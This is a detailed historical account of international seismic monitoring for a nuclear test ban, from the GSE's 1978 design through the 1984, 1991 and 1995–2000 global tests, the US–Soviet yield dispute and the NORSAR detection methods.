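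The GSE kept meeting through all of this. Dahlman explains that governments saw its work neither as a substitute for negotiations nor as a commitment to start them. A government that opposed a ban, or refused to discuss verification until the others had accepted one, could therefore send a seismologist without conceding anything. As a result, the group designed a monitoring system without knowing what the system had to achieve. Basham records that the experts found it hard to say where new stations should go because nobody had told them how small an explosion the network needed to detect.

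### The 1978 design

In March 1978, the GSE proposed a network of more than 50 stations, international data centres that would process the stations' data for all participating states, and the exchange of data over the existing telecommunications system of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency through which weather services cooperate. Weather services had to exchange observations several times a day, so their telex-type circuits already reached most countries, including remote places with no other fast connection.

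Stations would report data at two levels. Level I was a short list of measurements that an analyst read from each signal, such as arrival time, amplitude and period. Every station would send these routinely and as soon as possible. Level II was the recorded waveform, which a station would supply only when another country asked for it.

Suppose an event of magnitude 5 takes place in Central Asia. Its P wave reaches a station 5,000 kilometres away in a little over eight minutes and is recorded there. An analyst at the station measures when the wave arrived, whether the ground first moved up or down, and how strong the signal was in the first few seconds and in the half-minute after that. The analyst also measures any later arrivals or surface waves visible on the record. The national facility turns the measurements into a coded message and passes it to the country's weather service, which sends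 it round the world.

The data centre receives lists of arrival times from dozens of stations, but the lists don't show which arrivals belong to the same event. A computer program has to sort the arrivals into groups that could each have come from one source, a step called association. It then calculates the position, depth and magnitude of each event. In the 1984 test, the centres issued a preliminary list about a week after an event and sent everyone the same final bulletin about a week later.

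Suppose one government finds this event suspicious, perhaps because it was shallow and close to a test site. It requests the waveforms through a data centre, and the countries that own the stations send copies, for example on magnetic tape. The government's own seismologists compare the P, S and surface waves and judge whether the event was an explosion. The data centre does not make that judgement, and if the government wants to accuse anyone, it must do so through diplomatic channels.

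The design needed two levels because the telex circuits were slow. A typical slow circuit carried 75 bits, or about ten characters, a second. A Level I message in the 1984 test averaged about 1,100 characters, which takes less than two minutes to send. A five-minute waveform for one event at one station, with three directions of movement sampled 20 times a second and five characters for each sample, comes to 90,000 characters. Sending it would take two and a half hours.

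The number of data centres was a political matter. Several delegates said one centre was enough scientifically, and the Dutch expert argued that the group should therefore leave any demand for more to the politicians. The Soviet experts insisted on one in the Soviet Union. They pointed out that the weather network had three main hubs, in Washington, Moscow and Melbourne, and that the world's geophysical archives were also in three places. The final wording proposed more than one centre for "a reliability acceptable to all". Basham did not understand why the Soviets cared so much. A centre in Moscow would at least have let them check the other centres' results against the same data.

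### Treaty first or test first

Norway wanted to test the system at once, with an executive group that would produce results by the end of 1978. The Soviet Union proposed a trial with 45 to 50 stations and three data centres, but only after a treaty had entered into force. This followed from its position since 1958 that a ban should come before controls. If the trial came first, opponents of a ban could cite every fault it revealed as a reason to wait.

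Soviet experts also wanted the group's report to give an optimistic picture of what a network could detect. They asked for an extra calculation that treated every station as at least equal to an average modern observatory. Basham assumed they hoped to support their case that each country's own monitoring and exchanged data would be enough to verify a ban. The United States still held that verification required some form of on-site inspection.

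Suyehiro, the convenor for this chapter, had received so many conflicting papers that he could not write a draft. He met privately with American, Swedish, British and Canadian experts, and they proposed leaving the details until the CD had considered the whole report. Support for this plan crossed bloc lines, with the Soviet Union, the United States and Sweden backing a Canadian statement in favour of it and Denmark and Norway opposing it. American and Japanese experts then asked their Soviet colleagues privately whether the Soviet Union would ever join a test before there was a treaty, and got no clear answer.

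Seven years later, with no treaty in sight, Moscow hosted a data centre in such a test. The group had reached this point through small steps, each of which committed the Soviet Union to very little. In 1980 and 1981 many members exchanged shortened Level I reports over the weather network, and five countries also checked that it could carry large volumes. The WMO then authorised regular seismic traffic from 1 December 1983. The experts called even the 1984 exercise only a "technical test" and kept the name "comprehensive experimental exercise" for a later trial of the full system.

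The experts disagreed about waveforms for much longer. Western delegations wanted to exchange them more freely because a Level I report contains only what one analyst chose to measure. Other analysts cannot use it to check the reading, look for a depth signal that the first analyst missed, or try a new method. Albert Latter had raised a similar objection to the Soviet report from Kirgizia in 1960. By 1984, national studies had shown that waveforms gave better estimates of depth and position. According to the Conference on Disarmament's third report, some of these studies had also found that modern links could carry as many waveforms as anyone was likely to request.

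Until 1986 the Soviet side preferred to get the exchange of Level I data working and to share waveforms only on special request. This left each government in control of the recordings from its own territory, and it suited the many participants that had only paper records and a telex line. It also fitted the view that fuller cooperation should wait for a treaty. At the March 1986 session, some delegations said that the group's work was "organically linked" to progress on a treaty, and others replied that such questions were not the experts' business. The session's progress report (Conference on Disarmament, 1986) does not name the delegations on either side, but those that made the link called the treaty a "complete and general prohibition of nuclear weapon tests", the phrase the Soviet paper had used in 1977.

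### The 1984 test

The test, later known as GSETT-1, covered signals recorded from 15 October to 14 December 1984. The group described it in the Conference on Disarmament's *Quatrième rapport à la Conférence du désarmement du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques* (1986). Twenty-seven countries had signed up by August, and ten more, including France, Pakistan and Brazil, joined after an appeal. Seventy-five stations in 37 countries sent Level I data to experimental centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. Peter McGregor of Australia coordinated the exchange.

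The test was meant to try out procedures, and its results could not show how small an explosion the network would detect. Each country had picked its own stations, so they were spread very unevenly over the globe. The test did not include waveforms.

Most measurements went out within a day, which the group considered a fine achievement, but their content was less consistent. Every station was supposed to report at least 13 measurements per event, and at least one station in each country was supposed to report a longer set, which could exceed 50 for a large, clear event. Only 15 stations attempted the longer set. The number of events reported also varied by station, from fewer than one a day to more than 20.

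Stations also reported P waves more than five times as often as they reported the amplitude of surface waves. Part of this gap was unavoidable, because small or nearby events often leave no measurable surface wave on a long-period record. But the gap meant that for most signals the centres could not compare the two kinds of wave to tell an earthquake from an explosion.

At most stations one analyst could do the work in an eight-hour day, and some countries needed only two hours. Local events caused the most trouble. Several stations recorded hundreds of quarry blasts, and Scott Base in Antarctica recorded 1,044 eruptions of Mount Erebus. The instructions allowed a shortened report for such series, but analysts who read their records by hand still found the load overwhelming. Some did not know where "local" ended and "regional" began. Others could not distinguish small earthquakes from industrial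 explosions, and left out many weak events because they thought them useless. This was a sensible way to save time, but in a real monitoring system it would let each analyst decide which events other countries learned about.

The messages often failed to arrive. Thirty-one countries used the weather network and exchanged nearly 4,000 messages, including about 2,400 original data reports. On average, 74 per cent of the Level I messages reached the data centres at the first attempt, and 83 per cent after the centres had asked for missing ones to be resent. The rate was 96 per cent for Europe and 40 per cent for Peru, although Peru sent only 33 messages. About 5 per cent of the messages that arrived were garbled or wrongly formatted. On average, 87 per cent of the bulletins sent in return arrived.

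Bad lines and broken machines caused some of these losses, but the group thought poor organisation was probably the largest cause. Countries used the wrong message headers, changed them without warning, or announced that they were taking part after the test had begun. Weather centres needed four to six weeks to change their routing instructions, but the group had allowed two weeks for preparation. Some operators still split long messages into pages, which made modern automatic receivers fail. When stations had given the WMO proper notice, 88 per cent of their messages eventually got through.

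The procedure for recovering lost messages added to the traffic. The three centres sent their requests independently, so countries often had to repeat the same message several times, sometimes to a centre that already had it. The network also produced surplus copies, which added about 30 per cent to the load. Since each centre was missing different messages, each started from a slightly different set of data. In the last two weeks of the exercise, the centres consulted one another and issued reconciled final bulletins, a step that a single centre would not have needed.

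McGregor dealt with many of the faults as they occurred. Countries began sending him unplanned weekly reports on their traffic, which he used to find blockages and clear them by telex. The group recommended making these reports compulsory and asked for at least six weeks of preparation and three months' notice to the WMO. Other problems needed money to fix. Circuits to Africa and South America were so slow that the group saw little chance of exchanging large volumes of data with either continent until the WMO upgraded the circuits.

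The national institutes learned from the test too. In *Canadian Contributions to the Group of Seismic Experts*, North and Basham (1985) documented how they had collected and sent data from stations such as Glen Almond in Quebec, part of an existing network of 19. Campanella, Israelsson and colleagues (1986) reported that the American data centre used its experience to improve its program for associating detections with events. They also confirmed that the centre's automatic detector had flagged every P wave they expected.

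The clearest technical lesson was that stations should record digitally. At fifteen stations in six countries, a computer picked out possible signals, which an analyst then checked on a screen. The analysts found this easier and could make measurements that were impractical on paper, such as the strength of the noise at the same frequencies as the signal. At most of the other stations, analysts still read paper records. Several of these stations had installed digital equipment for the test but had not had time to change their methods. The Conference on Disarmament report concluded that every station in the network should record continuously in digital form and to a common standard. The GSE had recommended this since 1978, but its members had not yet agreed on the standard.

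## Soviet data, test-site calibration and the second global test, 1985–1992

The Soviet position on waveforms changed in July 1986, four months after delegations had argued over whether the GSE's work was tied to a treaty. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, had stopped Soviet testing that August and offered to make the halt permanent if the United States joined it. As Ringdal and colleagues recall, the change came when the Soviet ambassador to the CD, Victor Israelyan, said that the GSE's system would be much more effective with digital recording and better ways of sending and processing waveforms at international data centres.

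The USSR followed on 15 August with a two-page paper, *Seismic verification of the non-conducting of nuclear tests* (1986). According to Hansard (1986), the British minister Baroness Young told the House of Lords in October that the GSE had agreed in July, before the Soviet paper, to a large experiment in exchanging waveforms. She said some countries had prevented agreement at earlier meetings. The group itself dates its decision to 1987, so the July 1986 agreement was probably only in principle.

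Soviet experts had for many years stayed away from technical workshops outside Geneva, but in May 1987 several of them spent four days at NORSAR. One was Viktor Mikhailov, later Russia's minister of atomic energy. A Norwegian diplomat who accompanied them heard him call the demonstrations of the NORESS array "amazing". Chinese experts had first visited in September 1986, and wanted to see both the field instruments and the data centre's software.

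### Stations near the test sites

American scientists had meanwhile placed seismometers on Soviet soil, which their government had sought to do since 1958. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three stations around the main test site in each country. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) gives the purpose as showing that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. The stations would also collect data to improve estimates of yield.

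The Soviet leadership took six weeks to approve the scientists' agreement. The CPSU Central Committee's resolution of 9 July, *On building seismic stations* (1986), instructed the foreign ministry to tell the Americans that the government supported it. The scientists had already accepted a large restriction. Their memorandum of 5 July, the Academy of Sciences of the USSR and NRDC's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1986), stated that the research could succeed without recording any weapons tests. The restriction had little effect at first, because testing at the Soviet site did not resume until February 1987. The stations could still measure background noise and how well the local rock carried waves from earthquakes.

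The US government was less keen. In 1979 it proposed an American station at Obninsk, near Moscow, then withdrew the offer after the Soviets accepted it, because the equipment fell under new export controls. In 1987 members of Congress suggested that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea, while a Defense Department official complained to the Senate that seismologists had "no hard data" from Soviet territory. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) documents these episodes closely, but from one side of the argument, since Paine worked for the NRDC.

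IRIS, a consortium of university seismologists, extended this work in April 1988 by starting a joint programme with the Geological Survey and the Soviet Academy. By 1993 the programme had 11 stations operating across the former Soviet Union and was installing seven more. A similar number of stations in the United States sent data in return.

### Small arrays and high frequencies

NORESS, the array that impressed Mikhailov, grew out of ARPA's decision in 1976 to cut back the large Norwegian array. With less to run, NORSAR's staff began to experiment with a much smaller layout for events within about 3,000 kilometres. Regional waves contain high frequencies, which have short wavelengths. A P wave travelling at 8 kilometres a second has a wavelength of 1.6 kilometres at 5 hertz. The rock varies so much across an array 110 kilometres wide that such waves no longer match from one sensor to the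 next, so averaging the records destroys the signal along with the noise.

NORSAR and its American partners tested a 12-sensor version from 1980 and a 21-sensor one in 1983. The final array had one seismometer at the centre and rings of three, five, seven and nine around it. The uneven spacing meant that the distances between pairs of sensors varied, so analysts could choose the combination that best suppressed the noise at a given frequency. Fibre-optic cables carried the digital records to a hut in the middle, and from there they were sent immediately to NORSAR and by satellite to three centres in the United States.

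An array of this kind can locate an event roughly by itself, because it measures both the direction of the waves and the time between the P wave and later waves. Direction is usually the main source of error, because a small angular error shifts the estimated position further as distance increases. At 600 kilometres, an error of 3 degrees moves it sideways by 31 kilometres. A second array improves the estimate, since the two directions cross. In 1987 NORSAR built one, ARCESS, about 1,100 kilometres from NORESS. ARPA had first wanted to put it in northern Finland, but the plan met political resistance there. The site near Karasjok in Norway was on reindeer-herding land, and the Sami inhabitants consented after NORSAR agreed to make the seismometer vaults as inconspicuous as possible. Finland and Germany soon had small arrays too.

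The higher frequencies also made it harder to cheat by firing a test just after a large earthquake, so that the earthquake's waves would hide it. On 14 September 1979 the old Norwegian array had recorded a magnitude 5.8 earthquake in Kamchatka and, a minute later, a Soviet explosion of less than 1 kiloton. The earthquake dominates the record in the usual band of 1.2 to 3.2 hertz, but the explosion is easy to see between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz. Ringdal and colleagues believe this effectively eliminated the method. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one recording, especially as the earthquake was thousands of kilometres from the test site.

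### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

While the GSE worked on finding small explosions, the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about the size of large ones. In July 1974 they had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The director of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow. His secretary of state raised this to 150 overnight because the secretary of defense would accept nothing lower. The choice did not depend on seismology, since distant stations could have monitored any of the three limits.

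Both countries said they were observing the limit from 1976, although the US Senate had not ratified the treaty. The US Air Force's monitoring centre then began to report Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. From 1981 to 1990, American administrations publicly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

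Much of the apparent excess came from the same difference between the two test sites that had misled both sides in 1959. The hot upper mantle beneath Nevada absorbs a large part of a passing wave's energy, and the old, stable rock near Semipalatinsk does not. The Nevada relation that seismologists published in 1981 is

*mb* = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ *Y*

and the relation for hard rock at Semipalatinsk, given earlier, is *mb* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*. A lawful Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons therefore has a magnitude of

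4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176 = 6.08

An analyst who puts 6.08 into the Nevada formula gets

log₁₀ *Y* = (6.08 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.67

which is a yield of about 465 kilotons, three times the limit.

American officials knew about this problem. In 1965 the United States fired an 80-kiloton test called Longshot in Alaska, where the rock also carries waves well, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. In 1977 the Air Force centre's own scientific panel agreed unanimously that Soviet magnitudes needed a correction, but it recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. In the example above, the two formulas differ by 0.4 magnitude units at 150 kilotons. Subtracting half of that, 0.2, leaves a magnitude of 5.88, which the Nevada formula converts to about 260 kilotons. The constants the government used are classified, so these figures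 illustrate the size of the effect and are not the official estimates.

The treaty required each side, after ratification, to give the other the yields of two past tests from every geologically distinct testing area, which would have determined the correction directly. But senators hesitated to ratify partly because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough, and without ratification the United States did not get the data that would have improved the measurements. The two sides did not exchange yields until June 1988.

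There was also a dispute about random error. American experts described their estimates as accurate to "a factor of two", meaning that 95 per cent of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore be as large as 300. This was possible, but van der Vink and Paine put the chance of a 300-kiloton test being estimated at 150 or less at under 1 in 40. The tester would run an equal risk of an estimate of 600 or more, and could not know beforehand which way the error would go.

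The random error would also shrink if analysts combined several kinds of wave. If *n* independent methods are each good to a factor of two, their average is good to a factor of

*F* = 2^(1/√*n*)

or 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three. Surface waves and Lg could supply the extra measurements, but they are weak at long range, and stations inside the Soviet Union would record them much better.

Lg waves recorded outside the Soviet Union also helped. In 1986 the American seismologist Otto Nuttli proposed Lg as a steadier measure of large Soviet tests than the P wave. He had to work from paper records, but NORSAR had digital records from its large array, 4,000 kilometres from Semipalatinsk, and could calculate the average strength of the whole Lg wave train. Because Lg reaches the array by many paths through the crust, its average strength depends less than the P wave's on the rock directly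 under the explosion. The NORSAR scientists found that tests in the southern part of the Soviet site produced unusually strong P waves relative to their Lg waves. The explosions that Americans most suspected of breaking the limit were in this part of the site.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

President Reagan did not want to rely on seismology at all. His administration preferred an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole about ten metres from the nuclear device and lower an electrical cable into it. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and a recorder at the surface measures how quickly the cable shortens. Analysts can then calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave if they know the properties of the rock.

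The administration claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for tests above 50 kilotons in rock types that American testers already knew. Near 150 kilotons, however, an error of one metre in the distance between the cable and the device changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on the recording window. For Piledriver, an American test of 62 kilotons in granite, a window of 4.5 milliseconds gives an average of 110 kilotons, whereas a narrower window, chosen from experience of similar tests, gives 60. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismology.

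Specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats settle the matter. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* recounts that they proposed trying the competing methods on two real explosions, one at each country's test site, with both sides measuring both. The cooperation went surprisingly smoothly. On the eve of the first shot, the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* described American military transports flying across thousands of miles of Soviet territory, and a Soviet invitation to the American team to drill its hole at Semipalatinsk with its own rig. The Nevada test cost $25 million.

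The United States fired that test on 17 August 1988. Newspapers reported that the CORRTEX cables gave 155 and 163 kilotons, which taken literally was an American violation. Soviet seismologists, using distant stations, got 140 kilotons, which the Soviet news agency TASS said was the planned yield. The chief American negotiator said that the yield was clearly below the threshold and that neither side had a problem with it. If the test was 140 kilotons, both cable readings were within the accuracy claimed for the method. But, as TASS pointed out, American officials had been treating Soviet readings above 150 as evidence of cheating.

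The Soviet test followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, with CORRTEX equipment that the Americans had installed. The US government announced the same day that the experiments had shown that its preferred method was effective (Reagan Library, 1988). It later refused to release the yield of the Soviet test, although the Soviet Union had given permission.

NORSAR could estimate the yield without it. The Lg magnitude was 5.969, in line with earlier tests in the south of the site and consistent with the treaty limit. The Semipalatinsk formula would give a little over 100 kilotons for this magnitude, though seismologists fitted that formula to P waves. The P waves at NORESS alone would have been badly misleading. The array gave the Soviet shot a magnitude of 6.9 and the American one, which had a similar yield, 5.1. This gap is much larger than the difference between the two sites' formulas because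 a single station's reading also depends on the path the waves took to reach it. Seismologists therefore normally average readings from many stations.

A better check came in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. For four of the more recent ones, van der Vink and Paine could compare the yields with Lg magnitudes measured in Norway. All four agreed to within a factor of 1.3, the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX. Four tests are a small sample, but the signals were weak and recorded 4,000 kilometres away, and stations inside the Soviet Union would have given more accurate estimates.

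In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the charge of "likely" violations and wrote instead that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The two sides completed new verification rules that included on-site measurement, and on 25 September the Senate approved the treaty unanimously, 16 years after it was signed.

Calibration had removed the technical basis for the accusation, but it probably did not end the dispute by itself. Several reviews had already found no evidence of violations, yet the director of the US arms control agency repeated the charge to Congress in June 1988. Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete ban found the argument useful because it used up time. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote much the same in 1988. By his account, some officials saw it as an advantage that CORRTEX would be useless under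 a complete ban. CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test because it needs a hole beside the device before the explosion.

### A new design and its test

The GSE could now base its plans on waveforms. In March 1989 its *Fifth report to the Conference on Disarmament* (1989) set out a new design that replaced the telex-based system of 1978. Stations, including arrays, would meet common technical standards. Each country would have a national data centre that promptly sent measurements and waveforms to international centres, which would use the waveforms to check and improve their results.

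The full trial, GSETT-2, ran from 22 April to 9 June 1991 and covered 42 days of data. Peter Basham of Canada coordinated it. Thirty-four countries supplied data from 60 stations, 12 of them arrays. The Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts' *Progress Report to the Conference on Disarmament on the Thirty-Second Session* (1991) gives the early results. National centres sent about 500 megabytes of data, which would have taken a year and a half to send over a single telex line at ten characters a second. Many countries now used dial-up links between computers or public data networks, and some tried satellite terminals. The weather network still worked for short lists of measurements but only moderately well for waveforms.

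Participants also followed the instructions more closely than in 1984. Fewer than 2 per cent of the 36,000 messages contained format errors. But about a fifth of the detections missed the deadline, and the centres received more than 3,000 duplicate messages.

The stations were still unevenly distributed. Around half were in or near Europe, where they picked up large numbers of quarry blasts and mine collapses, while Africa and South America had very few. Stations on islands and coasts, where the sea shakes the ground, generally contributed far less than those in continental interiors. NORSAR estimated that the system detected 90 per cent of events down to a local magnitude of about 2.5 in Scandinavia and north-western Russia, which had a dense group of arrays. NORSAR's *Seismological Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (1993) reports that the GSE concluded that arrays should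 be the backbone of any future system.

The group had not yet studied how well such data could be used to distinguish explosions from earthquakes. It acknowledged that this was crucial for governments and said the new collection of waveforms gave it a common basis for starting that work.

### Four centres and one bulletin

Experimental data centres operated in Moscow, Stockholm, Washington and Canberra. High-speed links connected the four, although the satellite link between Moscow and Washington opened only a week into the test. As in 1984, each centre made its own list of events from the detections, but then used the waveforms to correct it. The centres exchanged their lists daily and took turns merging the four into a final bulletin for all participants.

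The centres' lists differed considerably. All four had reported only about 40 per cent of the events in the final bulletins, and at least three had reported 60 per cent. Only one or two centres had reported the rest. The GSE left the disagreement for further study, but much of it probably came from the difficulty of grouping detections into events. The stations reported about 65,000 arrivals, and more than half fitted no event. Many of these came from small local blasts that only one station had recorded. With so many stray arrivals, one analyst can take three weak signals for a small event while another takes them for a coincidence.

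Merging four lists could still leave out events. Ringdal (1992) compared revised lists from Stockholm and Washington with a reference catalogue and found that each contained about half of the catalogue's events. Ringdal and Kvaerna (1993) tried an automatic method that checks, for each point on a map, whether the recorded arrivals fit a source there. It found more events than any of the four centres, including four confirmed events that all of them had missed. It also reported 17 events absent from the reference bulletin, some of which may have been false, and missed one real event with only two usable arrivals.

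The arrangement was also slow and expensive. The final bulletins were due after seven days but usually came a day or two late, and a few were more than two weeks late. The host countries spent heavily on their centres, and NORSAR, despite its expertise, could not afford to offer one.

According to Ringdal and colleagues, the test confirmed that a permanent system should have only one data centre. Waveform exchange made it easier for the Soviet Union to give up its old demand for its own centre, because a government that receives the original recordings can check a foreign centre's bulletin itself.

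## The third global test and the prototype data centre, 1993–2000

The GSE's third test, GSETT-3, was a trial of a whole monitoring system with a single data centre. The experts had tested parts of such a system for weeks at a time in 1984 and 1991, and in 1993 they decided to build a complete one and keep it running. *Norway's NDC* (Mykkeltveit and Baadshaug, 1996) describes a second, equally important aim, which was to provide up-to-date technical information to the diplomats at the CD, who began negotiating a test ban in January 1994. Full-scale operation started on 1 January 1995 and continued until 2000.

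In March 1994, the group presented its design to the negotiators in the UN's *Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1994). About 50 primary stations would send their recordings to the data centre continuously. Another 100 to 150 auxiliary stations would store their recordings and send short segments only when the centre requested them. National data centres would maintain the stations and pass on the data. A prototype International Data Centre in Arlington, Virginia, would process all the data and return the results to all participants.

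Having two kinds of station saved money. The centre used the primary stations to find events, so it needed everything they recorded. It used the auxiliary stations only to improve the locations of those events, and a few minutes of recording were enough for that. A permanent international link cost $100,000 a year on average, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996), and the price depended little on the distance or the amount of data. More than 50 auxiliary stations answered requests by e-mail, which was free. About 24 others, mostly in remote places, relied on telephone calls, which cost more than $5,000 a month at some stations.

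Some governments had long objected to releasing continuous recordings in real time. *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*, an account by North and Stead, two of the centre's staff, says that rapid political change removed these objections after the 1991 test.

### The planned network and the one that ran

The August 1994 plan, which Console reproduces, had 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations. Two years later Dahlman told the CD that 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations had taken part, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1996). These stations were in 49 countries, and another 11 countries contributed in other ways, such as by sending bulletins from their national networks, for a total of 60 countries.

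The auxiliary network came close to its target, but the GSE had accepted whatever stations were available, and too many were in North America, Europe and Australia. Only 38 of the network's stations were among the 120 auxiliary stations that the negotiators chose for the treaty's permanent network, the International Monitoring System (IMS). The primary stations matched better, with 32 of the 43 among the treaty's 50.

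Recruiting countries was harder and took much longer than the group had expected, as Ringdal (1996) acknowledges in *Monitoring a CTBT*. New participants often needed money or technical help from another country. NORSAR, for instance, helped several national centres connect their existing stations to Arlington, as Mykkeltveit (1996) summarises in *NORSAR's contributions to increased participation in GSETT-3*. Dahlman told the CD that regional workshops had been the most useful way to bring countries in, but that the group had held them only in its last year and should have started earlier.

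The uneven coverage limited what the experts could learn. In regions with enough stations, the network detected and located events about as well as theory predicted. Ringdal took this as a reason to trust the theory for other regions too. This was reasonable, but the group could not yet check it in the regions where it had few stations.

The group also wanted 99 per cent of each primary station's data to reach Arlington. Only the data from France and Japan exceeded that level for any long period. The communication links were mostly reliable, and the usual causes of loss were power cuts, lightning and broken equipment at the stations. Most national centres kept office hours, so a fault at the weekend could last until Monday. Staff in Arlington sometimes could not reach anyone, and several times a national centre did not tell them about a problem at a station. By 1996, 23 of the 34 countries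 that had promised bulletins from their national networks had sent at least one. A six-week test like the one in 1991 would probably have missed much of this.

### From a signal to the daily bulletin

The prototype centre had to process about ten times as much data as any existing seismic monitoring system. It had to produce its first list of events within about an hour, compared with about a week in the 1984 test, according to a 1995 National Research Council panel.

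A program first scanned the recordings from the primary stations to detect signals that stood out from the noise, and then had to classify each signal by wave type. At an array, the speed at which the wave crossed the sensors was usually enough to identify the type. For stations with a single instrument, the centre used a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to classify signals by several of their features.

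Another program then grouped the signals into events and calculated the time and place of each, producing the first list. For each event on it, the computers picked the auxiliary stations most likely to improve the result and requested their recordings. A refined list followed within four hours of the event.

Finally, analysts went through the refined list and the recordings. They corrected the timing of signals, discarded false events and added missed ones. The result was the Reviewed Event Bulletin, which at first came out within 48 hours of the end of each day. The centre started full operation with 9 to 12 analysts working shifts seven days a week. From June 1996 they did the same work in a five-day week, and some bulletins took up to 120 hours.

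The bulletin listed events without identifying which were explosions. Each government judged that for itself, as in the 1978 design. The centre helped by calculating measurements such as the two magnitudes, and from 1998 it used them to screen out events that looked natural.

### Generalised beamforming

Grouping signals into events had caused the four centres of 1991 a lot of trouble. The traditional method starts from a trial location and searches for combinations of signals that would fit it. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of signals, and 100 unexplained signals can form 161,700 different sets of three. The prototype centre's first program for this step, ESAL, ran into what North and Stead call a "scaling problem" in October 1994, when a magnitude 8.2 earthquake struck near the Kuril Islands.

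Its replacement used generalised beamforming, the method that NORSAR had tried out on data from the 1991 test. It extends the idea of an array's beam to stations all over the world:

1. The program covers the Earth with a grid of 2,562 points, which puts neighbouring points roughly 480 kilometres apart.
2. For each point, it works out how long a wave would take to reach every station.
3. It assumes that an event happened at that point at a certain time, say 12:00:00. If the travel times to three stations are 6, 8 and 10 minutes, their signals should arrive at about 12:06, 12:08 and 12:10.
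4. It checks whether each station detected a signal close to the predicted time. In the simplest version, a match adds one to the point's score and a miss adds nothing.
5. It moves the assumed time forward a little and repeats the check, for every point on the grid.
6. Where the score reaches a set threshold, the program declares an event. It can then search a denser grid around that point and calculate an exact location from the arrival times.

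The program never has to try combinations of signals, so its workload stays manageable even after a large earthquake. But the time windows have to be wide, because an event may be up to about 280 kilometres from the nearest grid point, which can shift the arrival of a distant P wave by some 20 seconds. Unrelated signals therefore sometimes fall into the right windows by chance, and with a lower threshold the program finds more real events but also more false ones.

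The centre chose to set its criteria low and have analysts correct the automatic results. The analysts rejected about half of the automatic events, and about a tenth of the events in the final bulletin were ones they had added. For a typical day's bulletin of 53 events, that means they kept about 48 of some 96 automatic events and added five. In May 1996 the centre had two teams analyse the same data independently. Their bulletins differed mainly in the smallest events, close to the limit of what the network could detect.

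North and Stead's dated list of changes shows that the method came into service on 1 March 1996, so the first 14 months of bulletins relied on ESAL. Ringdal and colleagues, two of whom invented the method, imply instead that the centre used it from the start. The Conference on Disarmament report, written in August 1996, attributes a marked improvement in the system to new detection and association software.

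### Threshold monitoring

NORSAR's scientists used the same grid for a second tool, threshold monitoring, which gives the largest event that could have happened at a given place and time without showing up in the recordings. People usually describe a network by a different number, the smallest event that it has a 90 per cent chance of detecting at three or more stations.

To get this number, the program works out when a P wave from that place would have reached each station. It measures how much the ground at the station moved at that moment and converts the movement into a magnitude. A larger event would have moved the ground more, so this magnitude, plus a margin for error, is an upper limit.

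This example uses invented figures for four stations watching one test site. The second column gives the noise at each station as the magnitude of an event at the site that would shake the station equally hard. Suppose that a signal must be about three times as strong as the noise to count as a detection, which adds 0.5 to the magnitude, and that the margin for error in the upper limit is 0.3.

| Station | Noise | Smallest detectable event | Largest possible event |
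|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| B | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| C | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| D | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 |

The network needs three stations to locate an event, so its detection threshold is that of the third-best station, magnitude 3.4. An event above 2.5 would have produced a stronger signal at station A than any the station recorded. The monitor can therefore rule out any event above 2.5 at this site, although the network might not have detected one of 3.3. For a test in close contact with hard rock, using the National Research Council's slope for small explosions, magnitude 3.4 corresponds to about 90 tons and 2.5 to about 11 tons.

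On 13 May 1998, India announced two tests, of 0.5 and 0.3 kilotons, that no IMS station had detected. NORSAR was also receiving data from Nilore in Pakistan, less than 800 kilometres from the Indian site. Adding Nilore hardly changed the three-station threshold, but it lowered the upper limit on magnitude by about 0.4 units, to 2.5. A 0.8-kiloton explosion in hard rock would have a magnitude of about 4.4, and Ringdal and colleagues conclude that India probably did not set off the explosions it claimed. But the limit does not apply directly to the yield, because the same charge, fully decoupled in a cavity, would also have had a magnitude of about 2.5.

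At Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site, the upper limit was about magnitude 2.0 most of the time in 1997 and 1998, compared with a detection threshold of 3.2 to 3.4 for the global network. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because NORSAR used four nearby Nordic arrays, only two of which are primary stations in the treaty's network. The limit also rises whenever an earthquake or a blast elsewhere shakes the stations, and an analyst then has to check whether the disturbance could be hiding a test. NORSAR's scientists checked every peak above 2.5 in the last two months of 1997 and traced all of them to events outside the test site.

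### Who paid for the centre

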